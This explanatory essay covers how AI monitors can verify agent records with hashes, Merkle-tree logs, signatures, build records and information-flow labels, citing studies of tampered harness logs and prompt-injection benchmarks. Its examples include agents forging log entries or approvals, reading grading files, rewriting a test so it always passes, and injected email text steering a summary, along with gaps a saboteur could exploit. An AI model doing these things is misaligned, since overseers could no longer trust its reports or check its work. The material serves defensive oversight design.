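Financial auditors face much the same problem as AI monitors, because they judge a company largely by documents the company gives them. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after 1.9 billion euros of its reported cash turned out not to exist. The money was supposedly in bank accounts that a trustee managed for Wirecard. For years, the auditors had accepted documents that came through the company and the trustee instead of getting confirmation directly from the bank.

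International Standard on Auditing 505 defines an external confirmation as a written response that a third party sends directly to the auditor, and it requires auditors to keep control of the confirmation requests. When a third party holds a company's cash, the current US standard, AS 2310, requires the auditor either to get confirmation or to directly access information kept by a knowledgeable outside source.

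Direct confirmation fails if the third party lies too. In 2020, the two Philippine banks that supposedly held Wirecard's money said the documents were fake, and each suspected one of its own junior employees of involvement. Auditors who wrote directly to the banks would have received the same lie if such an employee had answered their letters.

An AI monitor can fetch a document from the system that created it, rather than from the agent whose work depends on it. The monitor needs the document's provenance, which is verifiable information about who or what produced it, when, and how it has changed. Many available tools establish only integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the document since a stated time, so they cannot show whether it was false from the start.

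### Hashes, chains and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a 32-byte hash from a file of any length, and changing a single character in the file gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the monitor in the backup case has the test log's hash from 2 a.m., it can check at 9 a.m. whether the log has changed.

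The hash doesn't show who wrote the log or whether the tests passed. The monitor also has to get the hash from somewhere a saboteur can't alter it, since a saboteur who can replace both the log and its hash can make them match.

In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the one before, so altering an old entry breaks its link to the next. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tried editing and deleting events at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The chain exposed the changes at every position except the last, because no entry came after it. A chain alone can't stop someone who controls the whole log from altering an entry and recalculating every later hash, or from showing two people different versions that are each internally consistent.

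A digital signature is harder to recalculate because the signer computes it from the document using a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly this text, so a saboteur without the storage team's private key would find it hard to forge the team's approval note.

However, a valid signature does not show that a record is true, or that the engineer read it before signing. Anyone who steals the key can sign anything with it, including backdated documents.

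### A log with its head published elsewhere

A Merkle tree reduces a log to a single hash. Software hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left. This hash, called the head, depends on every entry. The company publishes it somewhere that nobody with access to the log can change. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website security certificates, works on this principle.

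In this example, a log from the backup case has four entries. The third originally recorded that a test of restoring the backups had failed, and a saboteur changes "failed" to "passed". The table shows what happens to the hashes, using invented two-character values.

| Hash | Computed from | Original log | Altered log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry 1 | "Tests started" | 7c | 7c |
| Entry 2 | "Copy test passed" | 19 | 19 |
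| Entry 3 | "Restore test failed" | e4 | 5b |
| Entry 4 | "Change submitted" | a0 | a0 |
| First pair | Hashes of entries 1 and 2 | 3f | 3f |
| Second pair | Hashes of entries 3 and 4 | 88 | d1 |
| Head | Hashes of the two pairs | c6 | 2e |

The saboteur can recalculate every hash in the log, but can't change the published head, which is still c6. To check the third entry, an auditor needs only that entry, the hash of entry 4 and the hash of the first pair. With the altered entry, combining them gives 2e, which doesn't match c6.

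The proof stays short even for a very long log, because doubling the number of entries adds only one hash. A log of 1,048,576 entries has 20 levels of pairing, since 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. Proving that an entry belongs to it therefore takes 20 hashes:

20 × 32 bytes = 640 bytes.

Sending the hashes of all the entries instead would take about 34 million bytes.

Bindschaedler and colleagues combined a chain with Merkle trees and published a head after every 100 events. This exposed every change they tried, including a second version of the log. Recording an event took about 48 microseconds, and storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. They published the heads on a public blockchain, at an estimated cost per 100,000 events of $2.30 on a secondary network or $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. They consider write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. A blockchain makes more sense for a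 dispute between organisations that never agreed on a neutral party to keep the record.

The more often the company publishes heads, the fewer records an intruder can rewrite. If the system records one event per second and publishes a head every 100 events, an intruder who takes over the machine can rewrite at most the last 100 seconds of records. The intruder can still add false new entries, which signatures and hashes will not expose.

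Publishing the log's heads also limits what a thief can do with a stolen signing key. If approvals enter the log as soon as engineers sign them, a thief can sign a new approval but can't make it look like it has been in the log since last month.

### What an intact log can leave out

No check of a log alone can reveal an event that never reached it. If the restore test fails and the agent's software doesn't record the test, every hash will still match. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their recorder doesn't guarantee that every event reaches it.

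Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes an invented firm that says a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. The agent's log is signed and chained, and it passes every check. It lists three outgoing emails with attachments, but the mail gateway, which every outgoing email has to pass through, lists four. The auditor can't yet conclude that the agent broke the rule, because a person might have sent the fourth email from the same account. But without the gateway's log, the auditor wouldn't have known to investigate.

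For another email in Zhao's example, the agent's log contains an entry for a user's confirmation in the chat window, but the server that issues permissions has no record of an approval. The confirmation came from the agent's own interface, so the only evidence of approval comes from the agent. If the server's log is complete, this one email disproves the firm's claim.

Zhao also proves a general version of this point. Suppose an agent could take a forbidden action, omit it from its own log, and leave no trace in anyone else's records. The records would look the same whether or not the agent had taken the action. A rule based only on those records must give the same verdict in both cases, so it can never safely conclude that the agent complied. One well-documented violation can refute a claim of compliance, but supporting the claim requires a record that would have captured any violation.

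In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the reliability of working agents' records. A harness is the software that runs an agent, calls its tools and records what happens. The researchers made one harness keep a hash chain over its own records, then made it write false ones. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs. A second record, which the researchers kept outside the harness, exposed the falsehood every time.

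Records can lose information without sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected them and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, its records lacked tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record outsiders can check without trusting the framework's own software.

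The same study comes unusually close to testing how AI monitors handle doctored records. Dai and colleagues gave AI models the records of agents' runs and asked whether anyone had altered them. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. A panel of people did slightly worse, flagging 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean ones.

By contrast, ordinary software that compared the harness's record with the outside one reported 64 of 66 alterations in a different set of runs, and it reported no additions or changes in the 84 clean records. The researchers had set the comparison rules before these records existed. A model that knew the rules tried to add false entries and found one gap. After a one-line repair, the model failed in all 50 further attempts.

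#### Recording outside the agent's reach

The outside record covered the two things a harness can't avoid: communicating with the model and running programs on the computer. Both parts mattered. In one experiment, the harness changed a failing test result to a passing one before the model saw it, so the record of messages to the model contained the false result. The record of programs still showed the failure in all 11 runs where there was one to hide.

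This method can miss some changes. The outside record stores only whether a program reported success or failure, not everything it printed, so a change to the last output of a run can go undetected if the model never receives that output. An operator who controls both records could also falsify both. The model's provider could supply a third record, and its stored copies matched the outside record for all 708 model calls the researchers checked.

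*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) also records what agents do from outside the agent. It captures the network traffic of the agent and every program it starts, and the requests they make to the operating system. If an agent runs a script, its own log may contain a single command, whereas AgentSpy lists every file the script opened and every computer it contacted. The researchers found no significant slowdown.

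These records also showed behaviour that a monitor would have missed if it had seen only the test results. Bühler and colleagues ran each of 77 tasks three times. Among the tasks where all three runs passed the tests, they found agents doing something unrelated to the task in 18% of cases and reading the files used for grading in 7%.

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) assumes that attackers can't alter or delete the traces its AI auditor reads. To support this assumption, the system stores traces in an isolated environment where agents can add entries but can't read or change old ones. The auditor detected 72.8% of unsafe runs in the main test, but that figure doesn't measure how well it would do with forged traces. Even a protected trace can contain misleading reasoning that the agent wrote.

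### Build records and content credentials

A monitor may approve one version of a program while the company runs another. The software industry has developed signed records to prevent this. With in-toto, an open framework, the project's owner signs a plan that lists each step in producing the software and who may carry it out. Whoever carries out a step then signs a statement listing the hashes of the files that went in and came out. If someone swaps a file between testing and packaging, its hash after testing won't match its hash at the start of packaging.

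SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far people can trust such records. Build level 1 requires a record of how the software was built. At level 2, a hosted build service signs the record. Level 3 adds protections that prevent the build's own steps from accessing the signing key, so an agent that writes the build script can't use the key to forge the record. But the service will also build sabotaged code, and the signed record of that build will still be accurate.

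The C2PA standard, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, does something similar for photographs, videos and other files. It attaches "content credentials", a signed list of statements about which camera or program made the file and how people have edited it since. A hash ties the list to the file. If a monitor receives an image as evidence, such as a picture of a screen showing the promised weekly job, credentials could show that a particular camera took the picture, but not that the information on the screen was accurate.

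Credentials are also easy to remove, and many honest files never had any, so their absence is weak evidence of forgery. Even a valid credential can be wrong. In 2025, Nikon revoked its signing certificates after a photographer, without stealing the signing key, got one of its cameras to sign an image it hadn't taken.

### Labels that follow data through an agent

Signatures and logs can establish where a document came from before a model reads it. Once the model has read it, the text can influence anything the model does next, and a signature doesn't help identify which sources led to which action. Information-flow control addresses this by labeling data and carrying the labels along as an agent uses it.

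*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from a mixture of the two is untrusted. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If Ana, Ben and Carl may read one file, and Ben, Carl and Dee may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both.

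Before the agent takes a consequential action, such as sending money, ordinary software checks the labels. It blocks the action if untrusted text may have influenced the decision, even if the text doesn't look suspicious. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such methods, stresses that the danger comes from a text's influence as well as its content.

An agent would be nearly useless if a single untrusted email could block everything. Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, therefore keeps untrusted text away from the main model where it can. Suppose a user asks for a summary of three emails to be sent to a colleague. The main model sees only a label for the emails, such as "emails 1–3". A separate model with no tools writes the summary, and the main model forwards it without reading it. An instruction in one of the emails can't change who receives the summary, but it could still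 make the separate model write an empty one.

This last weakness matters most for oversight. If an AI monitor relied on that summary, the attacker would already have succeeded, even though every action complied with the rules.

#### Tests and costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Against an ordinary agent with no checks, 152 attacks succeeded, and none did once label checks were used. However, the researchers had marked as untrusted every kind of field the benchmark's attacks used, whereas a company would have to choose its labels without knowing where an attack will come from.

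The checks also stopped agents from completing many tasks. The ordinary agent completed 98.8% of banking tasks without the checks and 37.5% with them, while FIDES completed 52.5% with them. Many of the banking tasks involve reading a file and doing what it says, which the rules are meant to prevent.

AgentDojo has since become too easy to show how well such defences work. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that every model it tested resisted all 105 attacks even without enforcement. The labels are still useful because a model that resists known attacks may follow new ones.

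In *Flowsh*, Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) used a much harsher test. Flowsh adds labels to the shell, the program an agent uses to run commands on a computer. It records which files and websites each command reads, and holds back file changes that break the rules until somebody approves them. They ran it with GPT-6.2 Sol and assumed that once the model had read an attacker's text, the attacker controlled everything the model wrote. The table compares Flowsh with a sandbox that allows everything and one with typical restrictions.

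| | Sandbox that allows everything | Typical sandbox | Flowsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-type tasks completed, with an approver | 96.1% | 76.5% | 88.2% |
| Approval requests per completed office-type task | 6.7 | 5.7 | 1.2 |
| Programming and system tasks completed, with an approver | 77.5% | 64.4% | 67.8% |
| Approval requests per completed programming or system task | 9.7 | 10.0 | 0.4 |
| Office-type tasks completed, without an approver | 94.1% | 76.5% | 58.8% |
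| Successful attacks, without an approver | 51 of 51 | 3 of 39 | 0 of 40 |

With an approver, Flowsh completed somewhat fewer tasks than the open sandbox and asked for far fewer approvals. Completed tasks took 17% to 34% longer and used 17% to 55% more text. Without an approver, Flowsh completed every run of an office-type task that used only trusted data, but only 12 of the 33 runs that involved untrusted data.

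The approver in this experiment was perfect and refused every attack. Real approvers are much worse, as Anthropic's test with dangerous commands showed. People may pay more attention when an agent asks them once per task instead of seven times. In 39 of 45 attacks, Flowsh's first request was about the attack itself, so the approver wouldn't have been worn down by harmless requests first. Kim and colleagues haven't tested whether this leads real people to make better decisions.

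Labels can also spread until almost everything is marked untrusted. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, call this "label creep". In their simulations, good system design reduced the resulting loss of usefulness but couldn't fully prevent it. They conclude that systems also need a way to relax labels.

One way is to let a person vouch for a document. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email with ten tasks for an agent. A user who endorses the email once doesn't have to approve all ten actions separately. The paper's agent, which also takes the labels into account when it plans, needed up to 1.9 times fewer human decisions than FIDES. But the one decision matters more, because a user who endorses a malicious email has approved everything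 in it.

Newer systems may reduce task completion less. In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked where the details of each action came from just before the agent carried it out. This reduced task completion by at most three percentage points on any of eight benchmarks. However, they tested a more permissive version than the one their mathematical guarantees cover.

#### Labels for a monitor's verdict

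These experiments protected agents that take actions rather than monitors that evaluate them. A company could extend the idea to monitors by treating approval as a consequential action. Software would then reject any approval that depended on an untrusted ticket or log entry. This would enforce the rule that untrusted text may raise a monitor's suspicion but never lower it.

Label creep would be a serious problem here because the monitored agent wrote the code under review. If that made the code untrusted, the monitor could never approve anything. The company would have to treat the code as the object of review and label only the documents that support approving it. It would also have to decide how to handle comments in the code, which belong to both categories.

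### Safeguards for the backup change

For the code change itself, a signed build record can show that the backup program now running came from exactly the version the monitor reviewed. The monitor still has to decide whether that version is safe.

The approval in the ticket needs the approver's own signature, which should cover the hash of the exact change. Zhao recommends tying approvals to the details of an action in this way. If the agent adds a line after the storage team has signed, the hash no longer matches and the approval doesn't apply. The signing key should also be on a device that the agent can't operate. Otherwise, an agent with an engineer's permissions could sign as the engineer.

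The ticket also includes a promise that a weekly job will replace the nightly comparison. A signature can show who made that promise, but the monitor can get better evidence by checking whether the job exists in the scheduling system. This is the closest equivalent to an auditor writing to the bank, and it has the same weakness, because an agent that controls the scheduler could create a job that compares nothing.

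For the test log, a machine outside the agent's reach should run the tests, write the results and publish the head. The monitor also needs a separate list of the tests that should have run, because an intact log may omit one. Somebody also has to protect the tests from the agent. If the agent rewrites the restore test so that it always passes, the log will accurately record the pass, but the pass will be no evidence that the restore works.

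The head of the specification's version history needs to be published so that nobody can quietly change the record of which account added the paragraph on weekly comparison, or when. A person still has to review the edit itself. If saving the full specification with every verdict takes too much space, the monitor can save a 32-byte hash of the specification instead. An investigator can later use the hash to confirm which archived version the monitor applied.

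Doing all of this for one backup program would take a small company a lot of effort. It seems sensible to start with the evidence that most often leads the monitor to approve a suspicious change. In this case that is the ticket, because without it the monitor would have had to ask the storage team.

### What European law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes, support monitoring after the system is on the market, and let the organisations using it monitor how it operates.

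The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and delayed the duty's start dates. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the duty now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III, which include hiring and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products in Annex I, such as medical devices. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027.

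Article 12 doesn't require logs to be tamper-evident. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that it doesn't require cryptographic protection, and Zhao points out that it doesn't specify which records would settle a claim or who should write them. An agent's own harness could apparently satisfy the article by writing a log that can't be checked against any outside record.

Technical standards may require more. In September 2026, a European logging standard was awaiting approval and an international one had reached its final draft. A separate draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, requires tamper-evident audit records, but it isn't law. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which also isn't law, advises organisations that deploy agents to protect their logs and make them tamper-evident.

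The Act may not apply to the monitors in this field. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on its use, and an AI monitor that reviews code changes inside a software company probably wouldn't qualify. One that helps decide whether to hire or dismiss people would be much more likely to.

Providers of high-risk systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months unless other law provides differently, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. FireTail's *Article 12 and the Logging Mandate* (2026) gives the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Six months could be too short for an investigation of slow sabotage. If a company discovered in November that an insider had altered a rule in February, it might already have legally deleted the February logs. A published head would still prove that a log had existed, but nobody could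 recover the log's contents from it.
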